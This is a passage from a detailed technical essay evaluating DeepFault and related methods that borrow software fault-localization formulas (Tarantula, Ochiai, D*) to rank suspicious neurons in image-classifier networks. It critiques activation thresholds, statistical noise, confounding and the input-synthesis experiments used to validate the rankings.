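| 0 | P | 80 | 720 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 692 |
| 0 | Q | 60 | 180 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 982 |
| 1 | P | 70 | 90 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 2,858 |
| 1 | Q | 10 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5.6 |

All three formulas rank Q first with a threshold of 0 and P first with a threshold of 1. Failures tend to occur with strong outputs from P and with weak ones from Q, and each threshold reveals only one of these patterns.

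Very low and very high thresholds both make the ranking useless. If the threshold is so low that every neuron is active for every image, all neurons have the same counts, so they tie. If it is so high that a neuron is active for only one image, the neuron's Tarantula score is 1 if the network got that image wrong and 0 if it got it right.

Another problem with any threshold above 0 is that a neuron's score can change even though the network's behaviour hasn't. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its output 10 times as large, but the next layer receives the same values as before, so the network gives the same answer to every image. With a threshold of 1, an output of 0.5 used to count as inactive, but it is now 5 and counts as active. A threshold of 0 avoids this, since multiplying by 10 doesn't change whether a number is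 positive. The same is true of leaky ReLU.

### Few failures make noisy scores

MNIST_1 has only about 34 failures per digit, against 966 correct images, so a neuron can get a high score by luck. Suppose a neuron is active for 10% of images on average and its activity has nothing to do with whether the network is right. It should be active for three or four of the 34 failures, but there is about a 1.7% chance that it is active for eight or more. Eight would give it a Tarantula score of about 0.70.

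If all 150 hidden neurons were like this, two or three would be expected to score at least 0.70 for each digit. These would end up in the top k when k is 1, 2 or 3. If all 340 failures were counted together, a neuron would have to be active for 80 of them instead of the expected 34 to get the same score, which practically never happens by chance.

The problem is worse for smaller groups of failures. With four failures, about as many as there are for each pair of classes, the same neuron scores 0.71 if it is active for just one of them.

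Tarantula is the most exposed to chance because it can give its top score to neurons with almost no data. If a neuron is active for only one image of a digit and its activity is unrelated to failure, there is a 34 in 1,000 chance that the network got that image wrong, so about one in thirty such neurons would get a perfect score by luck. Ochiai would give those neurons 0.17, slightly less than it gives a neuron that is always active.

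Adding more correct images doesn't help much. In the small program that Naish and colleagues studied, Ochiai ranked the bug first 84.9% of the time with four to six failing tests out of 20, and only 87.4% of the time with the same number out of 500. More failures made a bigger difference to some formulas. With 100 tests, increasing the failures from at most five to between 20 and 50 raised Op from 86.9% to 98.4% and Ochiai from 84.3% to 92.6%, but Tarantula only from 79.9% to 82.5%.

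A researcher can check how much of a ranking is noise by splitting the test images into two random halves and ranking the neurons on each. Two lists of 10 neurons picked at random from 150 would share fewer than one neuron on average. A much larger overlap would show that the ranking is stable, although always-active neurons would also appear in both lists if the formula ranks them highly.

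## Whether an active neuron corresponds to an executed statement

The four counts treat an active neuron like a line of code that ran, and an inactive one like a line that did not. This comparison predates DeepFault. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of test inputs activates above a threshold, as a counterpart to code coverage. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes it as a variant of statement coverage, designed mainly for ReLU networks. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still uses the comparison to explain neuron coverage, noting that a statement depends on the statement before it, as a layer of neurons depends on the previous layer.

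### The case for the comparison

A ReLU neuron contains a small branch, since it outputs 0 unless its weighted sum is positive. When it outputs 0 for an image, it adds nothing to any sum in the next layer, whatever its outgoing weights are, so changing those weights could not have altered the answer for that image. For the same reason, someone debugging a program can rule out a line that didn't run.

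The pattern of active and inactive neurons also resembles a path through a program. With the pattern fixed, a ReLU network only multiplies and adds, so it applies the same linear formula to every image with that pattern and generally a different formula to images with other patterns.

Code coverage hardly distinguishes one image from another, because the network runs essentially the same instructions for every image. Pei and colleagues measured line coverage of the Python code and neuron coverage on the same ten random test inputs, and concluded that neuron coverage was a much better measure of how thorough the testing was. They also found that images of different classes activate different neurons.

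A ranking can be useful even if the comparison between active neurons and executed statements is imperfect. In programs, correct lines often run in failing tests and faulty lines in passing ones, yet the scores still locate real Java faults better than a random order does. For neurons, it would be enough if badly trained ones tended to have a higher ratio of misclassified to correctly classified images among those that activate them than other neurons do. An objection to the comparison matters if it gives a reason to expect this tendency to be weak or to appear in harmless neurons too.

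### What an inactive neuron can still do

A network computes every neuron for every image, so even an inactive neuron has multiplied its inputs by its weights and added its bias. Its outgoing weights had no effect on the answer, but its incoming weights may have. In a program, a separate line determines whether a statement runs, and that line is still a suspect when the statement is skipped because the line itself did run. A neuron's own incoming weights and bias determine whether it is active. If training set them badly, the neuron may output 0 when it should have been positive, which can cause the error.

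Suppose a network misreads 100 of 1,000 images of the digit 9, often because one neuron fails to detect the closed loop at the top. That neuron is active for 855 of the 900 images the network reads correctly, but for only 40 of the 100 it misreads. Its Tarantula score is 0.30 and its Ochiai score is 0.13. A neuron that is active for every image scores higher (0.50 and 0.32), even though the loop neuron is the one that needs fixing.

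A simple remedy is to score inactivity as well, by replacing af and as in the formulas with nf and ns. The loop neuron then gets 0.92 from Tarantula and 0.59 from Ochiai. DeepFault doesn't do this. Scoring both activity and inactivity would give every neuron two chances of a high score, so more harmless neurons would get one by luck.

Even the reversed score does not identify a neuron that is never active, because the neuron is inactive for both failures and correct images. Hashemifar and colleagues list eight typical symptoms of a faulty network, the first of which is that most of the network is inactive. The causes they give include large negative biases, poor initial weights and a badly chosen learning rate (the size of the steps in training). A researcher can find neurons that are never active without a formula, by looking for those whose af and as are both 0.

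Leaky ReLU weakens the comparison further, because an inactive neuron still sends a signal. The networks that Eniser and colleagues used multiply negative sums by 0.01. An inactive neuron with a sum of −30 therefore outputs −0.3, which is three times the magnitude of the output from an active neuron with a sum of 0.1. So the argument that an inactive neuron's outgoing weights can't be to blame for a wrong answer doesn't strictly hold for the networks on which DeepFault was first tried. The leak is probably too small to matter for most images. To check this, a researcher could set all negative outputs to 0 and count how many of the network's answers change.

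Some other activation functions have no "off" state. The sigmoid function, for instance, gives values between 0 and 1 and never reaches 0. In *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Ghanbari and colleagues considered comparing their method with DeepFault, but DeepFault's code worked only on the examples that came with it. They also thought that techniques of this kind work best on ReLU networks, and that applying them to most of the bugs in their collection would make little sense.

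An active neuron may have worked against the error. Say a network misreads a 9 as a 4, and an active neuron adds 3 to the score for 9 and nothing to the score for 4. The failure still adds one to the neuron's af. Programs have a milder version of this problem, since a line can run and compute a value that no later line uses. The relevance filter in NP-SBFL is one way to address the problem in networks. Some of DeepFault's developers also moved from measuring activity to measuring influence a year later. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) measured how important each part of a network is, though they used this to judge how varied a test set is, not to find suspicious neurons.

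### Choosing where "active" begins

A coverage tool needs no threshold to decide whether a statement ran, but deciding whether a neuron is active does require one, and the choice has a large effect. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) rescaled the outputs in each layer to run from 0 to 1, then measured the neuron coverage of eight networks at four thresholds. The table gives the coverage for two of the networks, both reading MNIST digits, and the average over all eight.

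| Threshold | Network with 5 hidden layers | Network with 10 hidden layers | Average of eight networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 78.5% | 85.6% |
| 0.2 | 61.2% | 16.8% | 22.8% |
| 0.5 | 15.0% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| 0.75 | 4.3% | 0.9% | 1.2% |

This sensitivity may explain why published results differ on how easily tests cover a network. In *DeepXplore*, all 10,000 MNIST test images together activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100%.

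In ReLU networks, 0 is the only threshold for counting a neuron as active that has a clear justification, because a neuron that outputs 0 has no effect on the next layer. Any higher threshold will treat layers differently if some have larger outputs than others, unless the researcher rescales the outputs first.

To avoid needing a threshold, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage in 2023, which measures how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, explain that this coverage can drop when tests are added. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding two more tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by updating the coverage only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the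 tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered coverage by up to 10.42%.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difficulty to networks lacking the discrete, well-defined units that code coverage counts, such as statements and branches. A network has such units only once someone divides up the range of its outputs. A threshold does this crudely, but it guarantees that extra tests never reduce coverage.

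A suspiciousness score doesn't need that guarantee, since it should fall when new passing tests activate the neuron. A researcher could therefore drop the threshold and compare a neuron's average output on images the network gets wrong with its average on images it gets right. But the neuron would then have no hit spectrum, so the debugging formulas would no longer apply, and neither would anything known about how they perform on programs.

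### Hard images can make a harmless neuron look suspicious

Most of the objections so far are about missing information. A more serious problem is confounding, where a neuron scores highly because something else causes both its activity and the failures. In the earlier example, smudging both activates the neuron that detects smudged strokes and makes the digit hard to read.

Suppose a test set has 800 clear images and 200 smudged ones. The network misreads 20 of the clear images and 80 of the smudged ones, giving 100 failures (F) and 900 successes (S). One neuron detects smudges. It is active for 90% of the smudged images and 5% of the clear ones, but does not affect whether the network reads them correctly. A second, harmful neuron is active for 30 of the failures and causes all 30. It is also active for 10% of the images the network reads correctly, where other neurons outweigh it.

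| Images | Neuron | af | as | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | Smudge detector | 73 | 147 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| All 1,000 | Harmful | 30 | 90 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 800 clear | Smudge detector | 1 | 39 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 800 clear | Harmful | 10 | 78 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| 200 smudged | Smudge detector | 72 | 108 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 200 smudged | Harmful | 20 | 12 | 0.71 | 0.40 |

On the whole test set, Tarantula, Ochiai and D* all rank the smudge detector first. More images wouldn't change this, because the detector really is active for a larger share of the failures. When the clear and smudged images are scored separately, Tarantula gives the detector 0.50 in both groups and ranks the harmful neuron first. Ochiai ranks the harmful neuron first only for the clear images. The error rate in the smudged group is 40%, and at that rate Ochiai favours neurons that are active for nearly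 every image, as the detector is in this group.

DeepFault analyzes each class separately, which removes one confounder of this kind. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that classes differ in how many neurons they activate. They measured coverage for 100 images of each MNIST digit at ten thresholds, and ranked the digits from highest to lowest coverage at each threshold. The 8s had an average rank of 2.1 and the 6s an average rank of 8.6. But some images within a class are still harder than others, and the differences between a messy 9 and a neat 9 may affect many neurons at once.

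The network's own confidence is a poor measure of difficulty for splitting the images because a harmful neuron can lower it, so comparing images of equal confidence might hide the neuron's effect. It might be better to train several other networks and group the images by how many of those networks get each image wrong. This would leave even fewer failures in each group, so the scores would be noisier.

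In debugging, too, a correct statement can score highly because whatever made it run also led to the failure, as Baah, Podgurski and Harrold (2010) pointed out in *Causal Inference for Statistical Fault Localization*. They estimated each statement's effect on failure with a regression that also included whether the test had reached the condition controlling that statement. This is fairer because the regression mostly compares runs that reached the condition and then ran the statement with runs that reached it but took another branch.

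It is hard to adjust for confounding in the same way for a neuron. A program's structure shows which condition controls a statement, and that condition is usually a single line. A neuron in a fully connected network depends on every neuron in the previous layer. If a researcher compares only images for which all those outputs are the same, the neuron's output is also the same, so there is nothing to compare. Adjusting for only some of those outputs can leave confounding. The more direct method is to change the neuron's output and see whether the network's answer changes.

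Hashemifar and colleagues describe their method as showing where faults are, and causal methods as explaining why they occur. The smudge detector shows a problem with this division. It would top the list only because smudged images are hard to read, so the ranking would be wrong about the fault's location as well as its cause.

### Two transfers with a clearer kind of hit

The same formulas have other uses in neural networks, and in two of them a "hit" is easier to define. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks Using Spectrum-Based Fault Localization*, Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019) rank the pixels of a single image by how much they matter to the network's answer. They call their tool PROTOZOA, and other researchers call it DeepCover.

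The tool makes many copies of the image and masks a random set of pixels in each by setting them to the background colour. A copy passes if the network gives it the same label as the original image, whether or not that label was right, and fails if the label changes. To get a balanced mix of passes and failures, the tool masks slightly fewer pixels after a failure and slightly more after a pass. It then computes the four counts for each pixel and ranks the pixels using Tarantula, Ochiai or one of two other formulas. Finally, it starts from a fully masked image and restores the pixels in order of rank until the network gives the original label again. For most images, about 10% of the pixels are enough.

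In the paper, a pixel counts as hit when it is visible, which seems to reverse the ranking. Suppose a pixel that is important for the label is visible in 50 of 100 copies, and 45 of those keep the label. It is masked in the other 50, and only 10 of those keep the label. Counting visibility as a hit gives af = 5 and as = 45, for a Tarantula score of 0.12. Counting masking as a hit gives af = 40 and as = 10, for a score of 0.83, so the important pixels rank highest only under this second definition.

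In either case, the experimenter decides which pixels to mask, so there is no activation threshold. All the copies come from the same image, which rules out the kind of confounding in the smudge example. Random masking also works much like randomly assigning patients to treatments in a medical trial. If the label changes more often when a pixel is masked, masking that pixel is probably part of the reason. The total amount of masking varies between copies, but it affects all pixels in the same way on average. However, heavily masked images look unlike anything the network saw in training, so the pixels that matter in them may not be the ones that matter in ordinary images.

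Sun and colleagues report that their rankings produced more adversarial examples (altered images that change the network's answer) than the rankings from SHAP did. SHAP is a widely used method that gives each pixel an importance value based on game theory. Sun and colleagues' method explains one answer at a time, and a highly ranked pixel is not a defect. But the same design could be applied to neurons by switching off random groups of hidden neurons on a fixed set of images and counting how often the answers change.

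The other transfer is for recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence such as a sentence one item at a time and keep an internal state that changes with each item. Ishimoto, Kondo and colleagues (2023) argue in *PAFL* that existing methods for scoring neurons don't apply to these networks because of this changing state. They first convert the network into a probabilistic finite automaton, a simplified model with a limited number of states and a probability for each move between states. Reading a sentence then becomes a path through the automaton, and any given move is either on that path or not.

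PAFL computes suspiciousness scores for sequences of n consecutive moves, called n-grams. For example, a path through states A, B, C and D contains three moves and two 2-grams, A–B–C and B–C–D. Ishimoto and colleagues score a whole input with an average of n-gram scores. They tested PAFL on eight datasets and three types of recurrent network, and found that the scores identified faulty parts when n was greater than 1. PAFL picked out inputs related to the network's misbehaviour better than an existing fault localization method did in 66.74% of the experimental settings.

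A move in an automaton is closer to an executed statement than an active neuron is, since it happens at a definite point and leads to the next move. But the network's internal states are lists of continuous numbers, and somebody has to decide which lists to treat as the same state. This moves the arbitrary choice from the threshold to the construction of the automaton. A suspicious move can help a researcher find inputs the network is likely to get wrong, since that only requires a correlation. But it doesn't correspond to any particular weight, so it doesn't show which part of the network to change.

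### Mistakes without a faulty part

Even if a neuron's activity could be measured perfectly, there might be no bug to find. A difference between a program's actual and expected output is a sign of a bug. Hashemifar and colleagues acknowledge that a network's misclassification need not imply one, because no network can be guaranteed to classify everything correctly. For example, a well-trained network will sometimes misclassify a digit so smudged that people disagree about it.

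A real fault may not be in any particular neuron. Kim and colleagues list several things that researchers have called faults in work on testing networks, including misclassified inputs, coding errors and badly chosen model settings. Most of the causes in Hashemifar and colleagues' list of symptoms are faults in training, such as unsuitable data or a learning rate that is too high. A bad learning rate affects all the weights in the network, so the ten most suspicious neurons may be no more at fault than the others.

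There can also be more than one correct answer to where the fault is. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) evaluated four tools that look for faults in the code and settings used to build and train a network. Earlier evaluations had accepted only one repair for each fault as correct. The study searched for alternative repairs that also fixed the model, and scored the tools against this larger set. A trained network probably has many more possible repairs, because changing one weight can often make up for a problem with another.

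The best defense of DeepFault is that it looks for a set of neurons and doesn't need the fault to have a single true location. Its ranking would be useful if adjusting the weights of the top k neurons corrected more failures than adjusting those of randomly chosen neurons.

The counts should work better for some faults, such as neural Trojans, than for others. An attacker plants a Trojan, for example by poisoning the training data, so that the network misbehaves only in rare conditions. If one neuron is active only when the attacker's trigger is present, nearly all of its active cases will be failures, and all three formulas can give it a high score. This would work only if the test set included images with the trigger and the Trojan's effect depended on a small number of neurons.

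### What studies of neuron coverage found

Most of the evidence on whether activity is comparable to execution comes from research on neuron coverage. Early results were encouraging, and some testing tools began to search for inputs that would raise coverage, in the hope of finding more errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), a short, preliminary study, questioned this approach. It found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that coverage measures define, while natural images were very sparse there. It concluded that the tools had probably found errors because they were searching for adversarial inputs, not because of high coverage.

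Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale in 2020. Six of their eight networks classified images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, and the other two predicted steering angles from driving footage. For each setting, they altered 100 images with one of two standard methods for producing adversarial examples. They added a term that spreads activity more evenly over a layer's neurons, and varied its strength to get different levels of coverage. This gave 2,095 test suites. They measured how well a suite detected defects by the share of altered images that the network got wrong.

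They then computed 64 correlations between coverage and this error rate, one for each combination of network, method and threshold. They counted a correlation as strong if it was at least 0.7. Only two were both strong and positive, while 33 were negative. The two strong ones, 0.76 and 0.75, came from the ten-layer MNIST network with the Carlini-Wagner method, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. For the same network and method, the correlation was −0.67 at a threshold of 0 and 0.04 at a threshold of 0.75. A researcher who used only one threshold could therefore have concluded that coverage helps, does harm or makes no difference, depending on the threshold.

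Part of the negative result may come from how Harel-Canada and colleagues raised coverage. The term they added to do this competes with the search for errors, since both act on the same small changes to the image. The average error rate fell from 65% without the term to 35% at its greatest strength. However, they also found no strong positive correlation in test suites from *DeepXplore*, which raises coverage in a different way.

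Later work supports this. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a study in which Yan and colleagues retrained networks on test images generated by a coverage-guided tool. Coverage rose, but the quality of the networks did not improve accordingly. The tool was also less effective than a standard gradient-based method. Kim and colleagues added in 2026 that many such evaluations rest on a doubtful assumption, because a test suite made only of unusual inputs can reveal many faults and still have low coverage. In their view, coverage differs from the ability to reveal faults, so a weak correlation between the two is not surprising.

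These studies are evidence against the looser claim that more activity means better testing. They bear only indirectly on suspiciousness scores, because neuron coverage is one number for a whole test suite and, unlike a suspiciousness score, doesn't depend on which inputs failed. Code coverage is a useful precedent. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite research in which it had little correlation with the number of defects that a test suite finds. Scores based on the same coverage data still help to locate bugs.

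One of their experiments bears on how to test the scores. They took 300 MNIST images that a network classified correctly, 30 of each digit, and altered them to raise neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.2 by about 40%. Afterwards, 45% of the network's answers were 8, the digit whose images activate the most neurons. The alterations caused these errors without targeting suspicious neurons. Errors on images altered to activate the k most suspicious neurons are therefore, on their own, weak evidence that those neurons were badly trained.

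## Tests that push the ranked neurons with altered inputs

Pearson and colleagues compared the formulas on Java programs, where they could check each ranking against the lines that the real bug fix had changed. An ordinary trained network comes with no list of faulty neurons, so Eniser and colleagues tested their rankings indirectly. They took images that a network classified correctly, altered them to make its k highest-ranked neurons more active, and counted how many it then misclassified. They did the same with randomly chosen neurons, and most of the evidence comes from comparing the two results.

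### Altering an image

Input synthesis starts from a correctly classified test image and takes five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of each top-k neuron's output with respect to the pixels.
2. Average the k gradients, pixel by pixel.
3. Multiply the average by a step size, and cut back any change that exceeds a limit.
4. Add the changes to the image, keeping every pixel within the valid range of brightness.
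5. Run the network on the altered image and check its answer.

Suppose there are two suspicious neurons, brightness runs from 0 to 1, the step size is 1 and the limit is 0.1. At one pixel the two gradients are 0.03 and 0.05, which average 0.04, so the pixel gets brighter by 0.04. At another they are 0.30 and 0.10, which average 0.20, so the limit cuts the change to 0.1. At a third they are 0.06 and −0.06, which cancel out, so the pixel doesn't change even though both neurons respond to it.

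Eniser and colleagues used a step size of 1 for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10, chosen in preliminary experiments. They limited changes to 10% of the brightness range for both. They write that this limit rarely applied, but their own measurements suggest otherwise for MNIST. The changes to an image added up to about 40 on average, the largest was 0.1, and their Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of their squares) was about 2.0. Changing 400 of the 784 pixels by exactly 0.1 would give a total of 40 and a length of 2.0. With smaller changes, the same total would give a shorter length. Nearly every pixel that changed must therefore have changed by the full 0.1, so the changes on MNIST depended on the sign of the average gradient at each pixel, not its size.

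On CIFAR-10, where brightness runs from 0 to 255, the limit on changes was 25.5, and the largest change in an image was usually well below it. The average change per pixel was less than 1% of the brightness range.

### DeepFault's results

For each network, formula and value of k, Eniser and colleagues altered 100 images, ten from each class. For the random baseline, they altered 500 images over five runs. The table gives the share of altered images that the network still classified correctly, so a lower figure means more errors. Each network had classified all of its images correctly before they were altered.

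| Network | k | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST_1 | 1 | 26% | 16% | 20% | 59% |
| MNIST_2 | 1 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 49% |
| MNIST_3 | 1 | 16% | 10% | 13% | 39% |
| MNIST_1 | 10 | 23% | 20% | 23% | 75% |
| MNIST_2 | 10 | 40% | 23% | 26% | 86% |
| MNIST_3 | 10 | 13% | 13% | 13% | 87% |
| CIFAR_1 | 10 | 20% | 16% | 90% | 79% |
| CIFAR_2 | 10 | 47% | 47% | 100% | 84% |
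| CIFAR_3 | 10 | about 62% | 88% | 92% | 91% |

On MNIST, the suspicious neurons caused many more errors than random neurons in 17 of the 18 comparisons shown. The exception was D* on MNIST_2 with k = 1, where the two were level. On CIFAR-10, Tarantula did better than random on all three networks and Ochiai on two. D* did no better than random on any, possibly because it favours always-active neurons when the error rate is high.

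Ochiai's 88% on CIFAR_3 differs from the random baseline by only three images in 100, which could easily be chance. With more suspects, Ochiai fell behind the baseline. Eniser and colleagues also report the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right class. With k = 50 on CIFAR_3, the average loss was 0.04 for Ochiai and 0.48 for random neurons. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 96% and 62% for the right class, so the images altered to activate Ochiai's 50 suspects barely affected the network's predictions.

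They compared the suspects with the random neurons using the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the results of two groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. For Tarantula and Ochiai they found a significant difference on all six networks at every k, and for D* only on the MNIST networks. A significant difference can favour either group, and for Ochiai on CIFAR_3 with k = 50 it favoured the random neurons.

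The test's unit of measurement is also a problem, because the ranking is separate for each class and all ten images of a class share the same suspicious neurons. With k = 1, the 100 altered images test at most ten neurons. A small p-value then shows that those particular neurons differ from the ones drawn in five random runs, but it overstates the evidence that the formula generally picks more influential neurons than chance does.

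A better method would be to draw a hundred or more random sets of neurons and count how many cause as many errors as the most suspicious neurons. Altering an MNIST image took about a second, so testing 100 sets with 100 images each would take less than three hours per network and value of k. On CIFAR-10, at 24 seconds per image, it would take nearly three days.

### A healthy neuron can cause errors too

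Eniser and colleagues expected that making a suspicious neuron more active would send "degenerate information" through the network and change its answer. When the answers did change, they concluded that the suspicious neurons' weights were insufficiently trained. The experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that these neurons strongly influence the answer, since well-trained neurons can do that too.

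A neuron might detect a gap at the top of a loop, one of the main differences between a handwritten 4 and a 9. It would be active for most 4s and correctly add to the score for 4. Among the 9s, it would be active mainly for badly closed ones, which the network often misreads as 4s. The neuron would therefore get a high suspiciousness score in a ranking for the class 9.

Given a neatly written 9, the network might assign a score of 8 to the digit 9 and 5 to the digit 4. If the neuron's weight towards the score for 4 is 2, an alteration that raises its output by 2 lifts that score from 5 to 9, and the network answers 4. The neuron counts as suspicious by this test, even though nothing is wrong with it. "Recalibrating" its weights could make the network worse at reading 4s.

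If this is what happens, the ranking still identifies, from the counts alone, neurons that favour the classes the network confuses the 9s with. That is useful for generating difficult test images, which was DeepFault's other aim, but it doesn't show which weights to repair.

The way the scores are calculated also gives high-scoring neurons an advantage over randomly chosen ones. A neuron with a high Tarantula score is usually inactive for correctly classified images of its class, and input synthesis alters these same images. Activating the neuron moves the image away from the pattern associated with correct classification. Many randomly chosen neurons are already active for these images, so the same procedure only makes them somewhat more active.

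A fairer control would use random neurons that are active for the same share of correct images (as/S) as the suspects. The two groups would then differ only in how often they were active for failures. If the suspects still caused more errors, that would show that the information about failures had helped identify them. Another useful control would use the neurons that most affect the scores of rival classes, chosen without looking at any failures.

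The test also alters only images that MNIST_1 classified correctly. The roughly 340 test images it misclassified are used only for the counts behind the ranking. The test can therefore show whether the suspicious neurons can cause new errors, but not whether they caused the original ones. It would help to know which wrong answers the network gave. If it tended to misclassify 9s as 4s in the test set, and also classified most of the altered 9s as 4s, the suspicious neurons would be more closely linked to the original errors. Eniser and colleagues report only how many answers were wrong and how large the loss was.

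### Why random neurons do less damage as k grows

On MNIST, the suspects' lead over random neurons grows from 27 points with k = 1 to 61 points with k = 10, but only because the random baseline gets weaker. Averaged over the three networks and three formulas, accuracy on images altered for random neurons rises from 49% to 83%, while accuracy on images altered for the suspects is 22% in both cases. The larger lead is therefore weaker evidence for the ranking than it might seem.

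One cause is probably conflict between gradients, since the alteration follows the average gradient of the chosen neurons. If k gradients have the same length and are unrelated to each other, the cosine of the angle between their average and any one of them is 1/√k. For ten neurons this is 0.32, so each gets about a third of the push it would get alone. Ten neurons with the same gradient would each get the full push.

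The most suspicious neurons seem to respond similarly to changes in the input. Eniser and colleagues altered MNIST images to activate only the top-ranked neuron, then checked the top ten. Of these ten, 78% became more active with Tarantula, 84% with D* and 90% with Ochiai. If the neurons were unrelated, we would expect about half to become more active. Neurons with high scores tend to be active for the same failed images, so the result is unsurprising.

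On CIFAR-10, the suspicious neurons respond less consistently. When the images were altered for the top ten neurons, 89% of the top 50 became more active with Tarantula or Ochiai, but only 15% did with D*. Conflict between neurons may therefore partly explain D*'s poor results there. The alterations also became smaller as k rose. Averaged over the three formulas, the total change to a CIFAR-10 image was 41% smaller with k = 50 than with k = 10, whereas it would have been about 55% smaller if the gradients had been completely unrelated.

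There are no matching figures for the random neurons, so nobody has confirmed that they conflict more. Conflict may also be only part of the explanation. With leaky ReLU, a neuron's gradient is a hundredth as steep when it is inactive as when it is active, so the active neurons dominate the average. The image was correctly classified, so its active neurons together pushed the output towards the right class. Strengthening a random sample of these active neurons may therefore make the network more confident in its answer, and a larger sample is more likely to do so. This would also explain why Ochiai's 50 suspicious neurons on CIFAR_3 left the network so confident, if many of them were active for nearly every image.

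On either account, the widening gap shows that the suspects resemble each other more than random neurons do, and it isn't evidence that their weights are bad. A suitable baseline would be one neuron picked at random plus the nine whose activity is most like its own. In the existing results, the comparison at k = 1 is the cleanest because a single neuron has no other selected neuron to conflict with. The suspects' average lead of 27 points there is substantial, though it rests on at most ten neurons per network for each formula.

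### What the random neurons had in common with the suspects

Eniser and colleagues chose the random neurons so that their spread over the layers resembled that of the suspects. They found that altered images were more likely to cause errors when the suspects were in deeper layers, and DeepFault breaks ties in favour of deeper layers. Without this matching, the ranking could have beaten the random baseline merely by picking neurons closer to the output.

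The match can't have been exact for every formula, because all three formulas are compared with the same set of random results, and on CIFAR_3 the position of the suspects depended on the formula. Eniser and colleagues attribute D*'s weak results on CIFAR-10 to the early position of its suspects. If they are right, the position of Tarantula's suspects may also explain some of its success there.

The random neurons were not matched to the suspects on the steepness of their gradients. This made little difference to the size of the alterations on MNIST, where the limit evened them out. The total change was 40.3 for Tarantula and 39.2 for random neurons. On CIFAR-10 the differences were larger:

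| Neurons chosen by | Total change per CIFAR-10 image | Largest change to one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | 6,576 | 19.4 |
| Ochiai | 4,825 | 7.8 |
| D* | 4,823 | 7.4 |
| Random | 4,988 | 11.6 |

Images altered for the neurons Tarantula ranked most suspicious changed by about a third more than those altered for random neurons, which probably accounts for some of the extra errors. Size can't easily explain Ochiai's results, because its alterations were slightly smaller than those for random neurons, yet accuracy on CIFAR_1 with k = 10 fell to 16%, against 79% for random neurons. These sizes are averages over three networks, so Ochiai's alterations may have been larger than usual on CIFAR_1. Scaling every alteration to the same total size would show whether size explains the differences in accuracy.

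### A second experiment without random neurons

Hashemifar and colleagues used the same kind of test for NP-SBFL, their method of ranking neurons layer by layer and joining them into pathways. They worried that activating a neuron in a late layer might deactivate one earlier in the pathway. Their remedy, multi-stage gradient ascent, works through the layers in order. At layer L it alters the image to reduce

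loss_L = −a_L + Σ_{l<L} (−a_l + |a_L − a_l|),

where a_l is the activation of the suspects in layer l. The terms −a_L and −a_l reward higher activation in the current layer and in all earlier ones. The term |a_L − a_l| penalises differences between layers, so that none of them falls behind.

They call this version NP-SBFL-MGA and compared it with DeepFault and with NP-SBFL-GA, which selects neurons the same way but uses plain gradient ascent. A statistical test guards against chance differences between the methods, but because none of the experiments includes a random baseline, it can't show whether any method picks better neurons than random selection.

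The comparison did produce a useful rerun of DeepFault. Hashemifar and colleagues altered every test image that a network classified correctly (7,066 to 9,631 per network), whereas the original experiment used 100. On CIFAR_3 with Ochiai, accuracy was 99.24%, 99.44% and 99.56% for k = 10, 30 and 50. At k = 50, the network misclassified about 34 of 7,634 images. This agrees with the very low loss in the original experiment, although the rerun's networks used ordinary ReLU.

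The MNIST results were much weaker than the original ones. With Tarantula and k = 10, accuracy was 57% on MNIST_1 and 80% on MNIST_3, compared with 23% and 13% in the original experiment. Between k = 1 and k = 10, accuracy rose by 18 to 28 points on the three MNIST networks. In the original experiment, it never rose by more than 10 points for the suspects of any formula, but it rose by 16 to 48 points for random neurons. The 80% on MNIST_3 is also close to the 87% that random neurons gave in the original experiment. The two networks are different, so this doesn't show that the suspects were no better than random. Running the random baseline on the new networks would have shown whether they were.

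### Stronger alterations or better suspects

NP-SBFL-MGA caused many more errors than DeepFault, especially on CIFAR-10, where its highest accuracy with each formula was lower than DeepFault's lowest. Hashemifar and colleagues credit this to both the pathways and the multi-stage procedure. The methods had different settings, however:

| Method | Step size, MNIST | Limit, MNIST | Step size, CIFAR-10 | Limit, CIFAR-10 |
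|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFault | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| NP-SBFL-GA | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.1 |
| NP-SBFL-MGA | 5 | 0.006 | 5 | 0.01 to 0.04 |

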